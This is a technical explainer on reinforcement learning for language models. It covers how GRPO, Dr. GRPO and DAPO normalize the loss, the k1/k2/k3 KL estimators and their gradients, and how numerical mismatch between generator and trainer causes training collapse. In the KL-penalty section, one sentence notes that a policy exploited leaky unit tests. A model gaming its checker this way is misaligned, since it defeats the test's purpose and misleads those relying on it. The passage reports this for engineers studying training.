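Suppose a group consists of a right answer of 200 tokens and a wrong one of 1,800, and the maximum length is 3,000 tokens. GRPO gives each token of the right answer a weight of 1/400 and each token of the wrong answer 1/3,600, so it pushes down the probability of each token in the wrong answer only a ninth as strongly as it pushes up that of each token in the right one. DAPO gives every token a weight of 1/2,000, and Dr. GRPO gives every token 1/6,000.

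Suppose a group contains one right answer and two wrong ones, of 200 and 2,000 tokens. The wrong answers have the same advantage, but GRPO penalizes each token of the longer one a tenth as much. Training therefore favors longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the right ones.

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model, its responses grew steadily longer, and many people took that as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues suspected that the loss function caused some of the growth. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, responses at first lengthened as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had begun to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy.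 GRPO also lengthened the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and Dr. GRPO again limited the growth. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divide the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They guess that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

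DAPO gives a second reason to drop the division by answer length. Each token in a good long answer gets too little credit, so the policy is slow to learn the reasoning in it. DAPO's replacement needs care in code, because a trainer that splits a batch into mini-batches can easily average over the wrong set of tokens.

### From plain GRPO to DAPO

The team added its changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each question:

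| Change | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | Leaves answers that hit the length limit out of the loss | 36% |
| Clip-higher | Raises the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% |
| Soft overlong punishment | Lowers the reward gradually as an answer nears the limit | 41% |
| Token-level loss | Averages the loss over all tokens in the group | 42% |
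| Dynamic sampling | Replaces prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

Two of DAPO's changes concern answers that are cut off at the length limit. The default penalizes such an answer even if its reasoning was sound up to that point, which adds noise to the reward. DAPO's soft punishment starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to 1 point at the limit of 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point, on a scale where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1.

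Clip-higher raises the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28 to keep the policy's answers varied. In the early runs, the policy's entropy fell quickly and some groups contained nearly identical answers, which the team traced to the lower bound of 1.2. At that setting, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 beyond 0.012, but it has no effect on how far a token at 0.9 can rise. The limit compounds across batches, so after ten batches the rare token could reach about 0.06 with a bound of 1.2 and 0.12 with a bound of 1.28.

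Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain. Groups with uniform rewards contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so the gradient gets noisier as they become more common. DAPO keeps sampling until every group in the batch has mixed rewards. This takes more generation per step, but the run reached the same accuracy in fewer steps and less time overall.

The table gives one score per row and adds the changes in only one order, so it doesn't show how much each would help alone. Three identical GRPO runs in an earlier study differed by more than two points on the same competition, so the one-point gain from the token-level loss could be due to chance. The team credits that change mainly with steadier training. The gains of 6 and 8 points are less likely to be due to chance.

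DAPO, which appeared in the same month as Dr. GRPO, agrees with it about response length but still divides rewards by the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) later did the opposite of DAPO on both points. The objective it calls GRPO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, but still averages over the tokens of each response.

### Three estimates of the KL divergence

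Trainers estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens because the exact value for whole responses would require a sum over every possible response. If $u$ is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, the usual estimates are

$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u$$

The standard choice was $k_1$. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) recommended $k_2$ as a good but biased alternative. He then showed how to remove the bias while keeping the variance low, which gives $k_3$.

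In the earlier two-token example, the policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.368. For the likely token, $u$ is 0.56, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are 0.588, 0.173 and 0.143. For the unlikely token, $u$ is 5, and they are −1.609, 1.295 and 2.391. Weighted by how often the policy samples each token, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average 0.368, so they are unbiased, while $k_2$ averages 0.285.

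GRPO uses $k_3$, which is never negative and varies little while the two models are close. If the policy gave the tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the standard deviation of $k_3$ would be 36 times smaller than that of $k_1$. At 0.9 and 0.1, the two standard deviations would be about equal.

### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

A trainer needs the gradient of the divergence more than its value. When the weights change, the estimate for each token changes, and so does the frequency with which the policy samples that token. The full gradient has a term for each effect:

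$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$$

If the estimate is part of the loss, as in GRPO, automatic differentiation computes only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]$, because the sampled tokens are already fixed data. If the estimate is part of the reward, as in OpenAI's PPO pipelines, the trainer treats it as a constant and computes only $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$. In general, neither term alone gives the full gradient.

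In the two-token example, the derivative of the true divergence with respect to the likely token's probability is 2.20. It is positive, so a trainer that minimizes the divergence lowers that probability from 0.9 back toward 0.5. The estimates give:

| Estimate | Average value (true value 0.368) | Derivative from the loss (true value 2.20) | Derivative from the reward (true value 2.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
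| $k_1$ | 0.368 | 0 | 2.20 |
| $k_2$ | 0.285 | 2.20 | −1.12 |
| $k_3$ | 0.368 | 4.44 | −2.25 |

In the loss, $k_1$ has no effect on average and only adds noise. The $k_3$ estimate pulls the policy back twice as hard as it should, because its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. The $k_2$ estimate is biased, but it gives the right gradient in the loss. In the reward, $k_3$ pushes the policy away from the reference model. It penalizes the unlikely token by 2.39 and the likely one by only 0.14, so training makes the unlikely token even rarer.

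Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the mistake of differentiating a KL estimate as a loss in several open-source projects and papers. They also point out that some implementations compute only part of the gradient because they ignore the order of the tokens. An early token can lead to text where the two models disagree strongly. A penalty in the reward on the response's total divergence counts that later disagreement against the early token, but a per-token term in the loss does not, even with $k_2$.

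*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a way to get both a correct value and a correct per-token gradient. The code adds $k_2$ to the loss, subtracts a constant copy of $k_2$, and adds a constant copy of $k_3$. The logged value is then $k_3$, and the gradient is that of $k_2$.

### DeepSeek's correction

The example assumes that the tokens come from the current policy. In practice they often come from a slightly older one, and GRPO corrects for this in the reward part of its objective but not in the KL term, as *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) pointed out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds the missing factor, multiplying the estimate by the importance ratio $\rho$:

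$$\rho\,(u-1-\log u),\qquad \rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$$

The factor $\rho$ corrects the gradient as well as adjusting for old data. On the first gradient step of a batch, $\rho$ equals 1, so the logged penalty is the same as before. But $\rho$ depends on the current weights, and differentiating it adds the term that is missing from the gradient when $k_3$ alone is in the loss. In the two-token example, the derivative falls from 4.44 to the correct 2.20. Treating $\rho$ as a constant because it equals 1 would remove this correction without changing the logged value on that step.

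According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, plain $k_3$ is most harmful when the policy gives a sampled token a much lower probability than the reference model does. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, $u$ is 500. The gradient of $k_3$ raises that token's log-probability with a weight of 499, compared with 6.2 after the correction. The policy rarely samples such tokens, but a few can dominate a batch's gradient. DeepSeek says the resulting noise builds up and makes training unstable.

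### Testing the estimators in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with fresh samples at every step, and put $k_1$ or $k_3$ in either the reward or the loss, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

- With $k_1$ in the loss, training should have matched a run without any penalty. Some of the Qwen runs did, but others became unstable, as did the Llama runs at three of the four values of $\beta$.
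- With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every value of $\beta$.
- With $k_3$ in the loss, the standard GRPO arrangement, training was stable despite the wrong gradient.
- With $k_1$ in the reward, the only one of the four with a correct gradient, training was also stable and the final models were better.

At $\beta=0.05$, replacing the $k_3$ KL penalty in the loss with a $k_1$ penalty in the reward raised Qwen's scores by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's relative gains were 16% and 4%. Only Qwen's results fit the idea that a correct gradient helps most on unfamiliar subjects.

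Shah and colleagues also put the estimates in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. These runs also beat those with $k_3$ in the loss alone, so the correctness of the gradient seems to matter. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the same $\beta$ doesn't restrain the policy equally in each arrangement. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave better scores in both stable arrangements, so part of the gain could come from a weaker pull toward the reference model. Shah and colleagues measured the entropy and divergence of the trained policies but could not use them to explain the difference.

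*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also found problems with $k_3$, in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at a time. It applies the penalty to a whole response rather than to each token, so the term $u$ in $k_3$ compares the probabilities of entire responses and can become enormous. On Sudoku puzzles, learning was stable with $k_2$ but ran into trouble with the alternatives.

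### Whether to have a KL penalty at all

Dr. GRPO and DAPO avoid these problems by leaving the penalty out. Liu and colleagues argue that in RLHF it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and that a program that checks answers is accurate everywhere. Without a reference model, training also takes less memory and computation. DAPO's team adds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) omits the penalty for the same reason.

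Some evidence supports weakening or dropping the KL penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

The argument from accurate checkers against the penalty is weaker than it looks, though, because a policy can exploit a program too, as it did with the leaky unit tests described earlier. DeepSeek also found that different domains need penalties of different strengths. Its training mixes mathematics with general tasks scored by a learned reward model, and the original reason for the penalty still applies to those general tasks.

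The KL penalty also helps when the rollouts are old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with generation and training running at the same time and the rollouts lagging behind the current weights. At lags of 5, 10 and 20, they compared runs with no penalty to runs with a very small one ($\beta=0.005$). Training was unstable without the penalty but stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on MATH at a lag of 10. So an engineer who copies "no KL" from a paper that used fresh samples may make training unstable in a pipeline that uses old ones.

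### Library defaults and how to notice them

Libraries offer these choices as settings under different names. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward. In verl, the user turns on the option that puts the KL term in the reward and selects an estimator called "kl". In OpenRLHF, the user selects "k1" and leaves the KL loss option off. SkyRL needs one setting for the estimator and another for the placement. Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss. The GRPO code in Lambert's lecture divides by the standard deviation, averages over each response and puts the penalty in the loss. SWIFT's *DAPO* documentation describes the higher clipping bound as differing from the usual range. Someone who moves a configuration from one library to another may train with a different algorithm, even with the same $\beta$ and learning rate.

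Most of this won't show up in the logged KL divergence. With fresh samples, $k_1$ and $k_3$ estimate the divergence correctly on average wherever the penalty is placed, even where its gradient is zero or points the wrong way. The curve's response to $\beta$ is a better sign. If $k_1$ is in the loss, raising $\beta$ tenfold won't keep the policy any closer to the reference model.

Verma treats responses that get longer while accuracy stays flat as a warning sign of the bias from dividing by length. This bias lengthens only wrong answers, so plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately makes it clearer.

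These symptoms may take hundreds of steps to appear, but a direct test takes seconds. An engineer can feed the loss function a made-up batch of two answers, with 200 and 1,800 tokens and known rewards and probabilities, and look at the gradient on each token's log-probability. If the code divides by response length, the gradients in the two answers will differ by a factor of nine. If both answers have the same reward, any remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, and the engineer can check it by hand.

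## Training collapse from numerical mismatch between generator and trainer

The generator and the trainer each compute probabilities for the same tokens, and their results rarely agree exactly. A loss function test on a made-up batch can miss this numerical mismatch because the engineer chooses the probabilities. The mismatch is usually tiny, but it has stopped a model from learning a trivial task, and it is one of the main suspected causes when runs improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse.

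### Why identical weights give different probabilities

A computer rounds after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the terms. BF16, the 16-bit number format most common in language model training, keeps 8 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But if the program adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258, which BF16 can represent. GPU programs usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller, but the result still depends on the order.

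The generator and the trainer add in different orders for several reasons. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which introduces a generator called VeXact, describes three:

- Inference programs use kernels (the GPU routines for operations such as attention) that are built for fast inference and don't work in a trainer.
- Some kernels add numbers in whatever order the GPU's threads finish, so even the same program can give different results on the same input.
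- A kernel that always gives the same result for the same batch may divide up its work differently when the batch size changes.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the generator writes tokens one at a time while the trainer processes them in parallel, and that the two programs may split the model across GPUs differently. They can also run at different precisions.

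In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few of many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token, and a tiny numerical difference can change its choice. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared such a model with an ordinary dense one in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In the dense model, the differences between the two programs were about as large as BF16 rounding would produce. The mixture-of-experts model also had some much larger differences, especially where the programs had chosen different experts in many layers.

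The mismatch hardly affects most tokens. In an example from the VeXact study, Qwen3-8B generates "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and the generator and trainer give almost identical probabilities for most of the words. At the position of "that", however, the trainer gives a 56% probability to a colon and a line break instead.

Unlikely tokens suffer most. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for a token, $q$ the generator's, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between their log-odds, then

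$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the ratio is 1.001 for a token with $p=0.99$ and 1.095 for one with $p=0.1$. Yu and colleagues found that $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on how confident the model is, so most of the difference between likely and unlikely tokens comes from the factor $1-p$. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) derives a bound on the mismatch that contains the same factor.

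### How small errors add up

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so differences in log-probability add up across tokens. For example, in a response of 10,000 tokens, the two programs' log-probabilities might differ by 0.001 on each token, which is a difference of about 0.1% in that token's probability.

If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel. Their total is typically $0.001\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole response differ by about 10%. If the errors all have the same sign, the total is $0.001\times10{,}000=10$, and the probabilities differ by a factor of about 22,000.

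Real errors are partly random and partly systematic. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* traces one kind of training failure to rounding errors that are biased in one direction and compound. Sampling also introduces a bias. It favors tokens to which the generator assigns a higher probability than the trainer does, so the trainer's log-probabilities for the sampled tokens are lower on average. For small errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average difference is about $-\sigma^2/2$ per token. This is negligible at $\sigma=0.001$, but at $\sigma=0.1$ it adds up to −50 over 10,000 tokens.

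An early error also changes the text that later tokens follow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, prove that the error in the policy gradient is at most

$$2B\,\Delta\,T^2$$

where $T$ is the length of the response, $\Delta$ the largest distance between the two programs' next-token distributions, and $B$ the largest gradient of a single token's log-probability. Doubling the length quadruples the bound. This is a worst case, and a loose one. With $\Delta=0.001$ and $T=10{,}000$ it equals $200{,}000B$, although two such gradients can never differ by more than $2BT=20{,}000B$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call bounds of this kind vacuous for long responses.

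A large total error doesn't always spoil the gradient. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) used a generator with 8-bit weights. Its log-probabilities were off by about 0.02 per token and 8.9 over long responses. After they corrected for the token-level error, the bias left in the gradient was no larger than the ordinary noise.

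### The toy task that TRL could not learn

Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a fault that developers found while testing new code for the TRL library, a version of GRPO that generates and trains at the same time. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the simplest task they could think of, with a reward equal to minus the number of tokens in the response. The best policy is to end the response immediately, and any working algorithm should learn this in a handful of steps. With the default settings, the model didn't learn it. In one run, its reward was still between −101 and −96 when a working configuration had improved from −109 to −20.

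The standard GRPO trainer, which had been in use for much longer, failed in the same way, so the new code was not the cause. The developers then varied the precision and the learning rate. FP32 is the 32-bit format, and FP16 is a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16.

| Stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Generator | Learning rate | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | No (the default) |
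| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |

The fifth configuration failed for a different reason. Its trainer stored weights in BF16, which rounds away small updates. The next BF16 number after 1 is 1.0078, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. An update that small can change only very small weights.

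In the default configuration, the trainer computed in FP32 and the generator in BF16. To measure the effect, the developers also ran the trainer's current weights in BF16 on every batch. This let them split the logarithm of the importance ratio into two parts:

$$\log\rho_t=\alpha_t+\beta_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the change in a token's log-probability under the BF16 model since the token was generated, and $\beta_t$ is the difference between the FP32 and BF16 log-probabilities with the same weights. This $\beta_t$ is unrelated to the KL weight. Its average absolute value was 0.076, and exactly 0 when the trainer also computed in BF16. The signed average was −0.0105, with a standard deviation of 0.149. The sampling effect alone would produce an average of about −0.0111, though Hugging Face takes the negative average as a sign of systematic bias.

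The developers first suspected that $\beta_t$ was distorting the advantages, since each advantage is multiplied by the ratio. The average distortion was only about 8%, and the distribution of the weighted advantages was nearly the same in good and bad runs. Two sets of experiments then identified the cause:

- They removed $\beta_t$ from the ratio, either by setting the ratio to 1 or by computing it from the BF16 run. The model learned, although the trainer still computed its gradients in FP32, so the precision of the gradients was not the problem.
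- They left $\beta_t$ in the ratio but raised the clipping threshold from 0.2 to 10, which in effect turns clipping off. The model learned again.

The numerical gap therefore harmed training through clipping. If a token has a positive advantage and $\beta_t=0.25$, and the policy has not changed, the ratio is $e^{0.25}=1.28$. This is above the limit of 1.2, so the token gets no gradient. Hugging Face calls this "phantom clipping". At the third step, when the policy had barely moved, the default run clipped 13.5% of tokens and the run with matching precision clipped 1.0%.

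Losing about a seventh of the tokens could stop learning because clipping probably removed a much larger share of the signal. The gaps between generator and trainer were about 50 times as large on rare tokens as on common ones, and rare tokens also tend to have the largest gradients. Each update moved the BF16 model about as far as in the working run but improved it only a fifth as much.

The toy task exposed the fault because it left few other possible explanations for the model's failure to learn. The best answer was known, the reward was exact, and 100 steps were enough to see whether the model was learning. On mathematics problems, a flat curve could have meant that the problems were too hard. An engineer might also have raised the learning rate to $10^{-5}$, seen the model learn, and moved on without fixing the fault.

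Hugging Face's standard advice is to store weights in FP32 but have the trainer compute in BF16, like the generator. The case involves one small model, in a run where it never started learning. It provides less evidence about a generator and trainer that both use BF16 but run different kernels, because Hugging Face treats the remaining numerical difference between them as negligible. That difference may matter in longer runs on larger models.

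### Sudden collapse at ByteDance

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes four GRPO runs at ByteDance in which Qwen3-14B-Base learned to solve problems by calling tools over several turns. Each step used 1,024 rollouts (16 for each of 64 prompts) and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. All four runs improved for a while before the gradients exploded and the model collapsed.

The usual remedies did not help. Some runs made four updates per batch, so their later updates used slightly old rollouts, but runs that made only one update also collapsed. This suggested that the cause was the gap between the generator and the trainer rather than the algorithm. A later summary, *LLM-RL Training Stability*, reports that the size of the gap depended on the hardware, and was smallest on Nvidia's H20 GPUs, larger on L20s and largest on A100s.

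This is a good investigation, but it has no control runs without the mismatch, so the four runs can't establish the cause. The team has since revised the post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of figures.

### Is BF16 rounding the cause?

Qi and colleagues argue that the root cause is BF16. Both BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits, but they divide them differently:

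| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the exponent (range) | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for the fraction (precision) | 7 | 10 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | about $3.4\times10^{38}$ | about 66,000 |

FP16's steps are eight times finer than BF16's, but its range is so narrow that small gradients can round to zero. Trainers avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. BF16 needs no such scaling, which helped make it standard for pretraining. Qi and colleagues argue that precision matters more than range in RL, because pretraining has already settled the range of the model's weights and activations.

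The first experiment measured the mismatch without any training. Responses were sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and their probabilities were recomputed in a trainer. The gap between the generator's and trainer's probabilities for a whole response was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. With BF16, the gap grew with response length. Benchmark scores were about the same in both formats, so FP16 does not make the model itself better.

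The training test used the 1,460 MATH problems that the model solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. Since the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound pipeline should bring training accuracy close to 100%, and a result below about 95% suggests a fault in the method. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in the verl library and 84% in the Oat library, then collapsed. The best BF16 run, which used an importance-ratio correction, stayed stable but reached only 95% training accuracy and 34% on AIME 2024. FP16 reached 99% training accuracy and 39% on AIME 2024.

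FP16 both shrinks the mismatch and makes the trainer's gradients more precise. In another experiment, which separates these effects, Qi and colleagues kept the trainer in BF16 and raised only the generator's precision. Training stayed stable for longer, and with an FP32 generator it didn't collapse at all, although generation was nearly three times slower. Since the trainer's arithmetic hadn't changed, these results point to the generator's rounding errors as the cause of the collapse.

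The result looks inconsistent with the TRL case, where training failed because the two precisions differed. One likely explanation is that the old probability in the importance ratio comes from different places. TRL took it from the generator, so the numerical gap could trigger clipping. In Qi and colleagues' GRPO formula, the trainer computes both probabilities, so the gap doesn't enter the clipped ratio.

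FP16 also gave more stable or faster training on a 14-billion-parameter dense model, a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues don't claim FP16 is always best, and they expect its narrow range could cause overflow in very large models.

Qi and colleagues observed that the mismatch grew before runs collapsed, until for some tokens one program gave a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. The number format was the same throughout, so something about the training must have made the rounding errors larger. The researchers suspect a bias in the optimization.

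### Is it an optimization problem?

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset, with one update per batch and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch between generator and trainer rose sharply. The gradient had also been growing, although it should shrink as a model fits its training data, so they concluded that it was increasingly made up of noise.

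When they cut the learning rate to $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed low. They argue that the lower rate did more than slow training down, because the curve had a different shape, with a sudden surge around step 1,500. In their view, bad updates move the weights into regions where the model amplifies rounding errors.

A small learning rate can help because it reduces noise faster than it reduces progress. For a learning rate $\eta$, the expected gain from one step is at least roughly

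$$\eta\,\|\nabla J\|^2-\tfrac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,V$$

where $\nabla J$ is the true gradient, $V$ the noise in its estimate, and $L$ a limit on how sharply the objective curves. (The formula leaves out terms for bias.) Halving $\eta$ halves the first term but cuts the penalty for noise to a quarter.

A low learning rate from the start would waste the early steps, when training is healthy. Zhang and colleagues therefore time the decay by a warning sign, a surge in response length. In both of their models, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, around step 100. They multiply the step number of this surge by 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value.

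On the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came near step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps prevented collapse, but halving every 250 steps only delayed it. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the surge came near step 90, and halving every 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 therefore comes from the same two models on which it was tested.

Their most direct challenge to Qi and colleagues is an FP16 run that collapsed much as the BF16 run had; the schedule stabilized it. FP16 is therefore not always enough to prevent collapse. But this appears to be a single run, and it differed from Qi and colleagues' main test in the model, the data and the number of updates per batch, so it doesn't show which difference mattered.

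Lower learning rates reduce many kinds of instability, so the schedule's success does not prove that optimization causes the collapse. They would also slow a feedback loop in which rounding errors produce bad updates and those updates make the model more sensitive to rounding. If the collapse happens this way, both papers are partly right.

The two papers' results seem to conflict on whether the numerical error grows during training. Li, Zhou and Lan separated this error from the effect of old weights by running the trainer with exactly the weights that the generator had used. With their 8-bit generator, the numerical part stayed near 0.02 per token, while the part due to old weights grew by two orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues gave their generator current weights at every step, and the mismatch still grew. However, Li, Zhou and Lan trained for only 40 steps and deliberately studied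 runs that had not collapsed. The numerical error may stay constant early on and grow only later, when training is already going wrong.

### Training without the mismatch

The experiments so far changed the size of the mismatch or slowed its growth. The VeXact study removes it by replacing vLLM with VeXact, without changing the algorithm, data or learning rate. VeXact uses the same model code as the trainer, and its kernels always add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit.

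The first comparison used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO that makes one update per batch and has no clipping. With vLLM, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on AIME 2024 from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, and the training reward reached 0.753 and the validation reward 0.534. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

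The second comparison used GRPO with four updates per batch on the dense model. Pipelines can get the old probability in the importance ratio in two ways, and the study tried both:

| Source of the old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact (trainer and generator agree) | Stays around 0.93 |
| The trainer recomputes it | Falls from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partly recovers, then drops to nearly 0 after step 1,665 |
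| vLLM reports it | Falls to about 0.4 and doesn't collapse to 0 |

When the trainer recomputes the old probability, the ratio is relative to a policy that did not generate the text. Using the probability vLLM reports corrects the ratio, but each update still improves the trainer's version of the policy, and the generator's version may not improve with it. The study checked whether tokens with positive advantages became more likely after an update and those with negative advantages less likely. In the first ten steps, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way in a run with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that moves one token the right way would normally move some others the wrong way.

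The GRPO comparison also gave the same result with two other random seeds, a different dataset and a small Llama model. It is the best evidence that mismatch alone can cause collapse, since little else differed between the runs. It also shows that low precision is not harmful if both programs round the same way, which is consistent with the TRL run that learned with BF16 arithmetic on both sides.

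VeXact can't show why the mismatch grows, or whether a lower learning rate would also have saved the vLLM runs. The study covered only mathematics and did not test the 4-billion-parameter model whose FP16 run collapsed. If that setup still collapsed with VeXact, the mismatch would be a symptom of some other problem, and if it didn't, the small errors that remain in FP16 would be enough to cause harm.

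### Signs of a growing mismatch

The logged KL divergence between the old and new policies, which many engineers would check first, can fail to reveal the problem. When the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, this metric compares the trainer with itself. In the VeXact study, it stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

In the same run, the size of the gradient rose only after the reward had begun to fall, so it gave no advance warning of the drop. The reward partially recovered after step 650, which might have misled an engineer who checked the run then into thinking the problem had passed.

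Measuring the mismatch directly is better. Before the first update on a batch, when the generator and trainer should have the same weights, the pipeline can compare their log-probabilities for the same tokens. The average difference alone is not enough. In the study's GRPO run with vLLM, the average difference per batch was small, but some tokens differed by about 1, which means one program gave them about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

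A large difference alone does not identify the fault, because a wrong temperature or a failed weight copy would also cause one. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) points out that the mismatch also makes other pipeline changes hard to debug. If a new algorithm or kernel makes training collapse, the engineer can't easily tell whether the change is wrong or has only made an existing mismatch worse.

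## Correcting the numerical mismatch or removing it

Engineers can correct each update for the numerical mismatch between the generator and the trainer, which takes a few lines of code. Or they can remove the mismatch by making the two programs do exactly the same arithmetic, which means replacing many of their kernels.

### Truncated importance sampling

Suppose that, with the same weights, the generator gives a token $a$ the probability $q(a)$ and the trainer gives it $p(a)$. The update should average over tokens drawn from $p$, but the pipeline draws them from $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(a)$ turns one average into the other:

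$$\sum_a p(a)\,\hat A\,\nabla\log p(a)=\sum_a q(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,\hat A\,\nabla\log p(a)$$

The trainer can use the generator's tokens if it multiplies each token's gradient by the weight $w=p/q$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $q$ is the generator's. If only two tokens are possible, and the generator gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the trainer gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the weights are 0.78 and 3. The generator samples the second token 10% of the time and its gradient is multiplied by 3, so its share of the update is 0.3, the same as the trainer's probability.

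However, $w$ has no upper limit. A token with $q=0.0001$ and $p=0.5$ has a weight of 5,000. The generator rarely samples such a token, but when it does, that token can outweigh the rest of the batch. Truncated importance sampling (TIS), which Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied to this problem, replaces $w$ with $\min(w,C)$ for some constant $C$. Truncation biases the estimate but reduces the variance of the weights. With $C=2$ in the two-token example, the second token's share falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the variance falls from 0.44 to 0.13.

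There is no lower limit, because weights below 1 do little harm. In a mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues trained, tokens with weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance.

PPO and GRPO already contain an importance ratio $\rho$, so the pipeline has to keep track of three policies: the generator's, the trainer's version of the same weights, and the policy after some updates. TIS takes both probabilities in $\rho$ from the trainer and puts the new weight outside the clipping:

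$$\min(w,C)\cdot\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A\big)$$

Putting the generator's probability in the denominator of $\rho$ instead would make the mismatch trigger clipping, as in the TRL case. The code has to treat $w$ as a constant when it computes gradients, and the generator has to return the probabilities it sampled from, including the effect of temperature. Yao and colleagues had to patch vLLM to get these probabilities.

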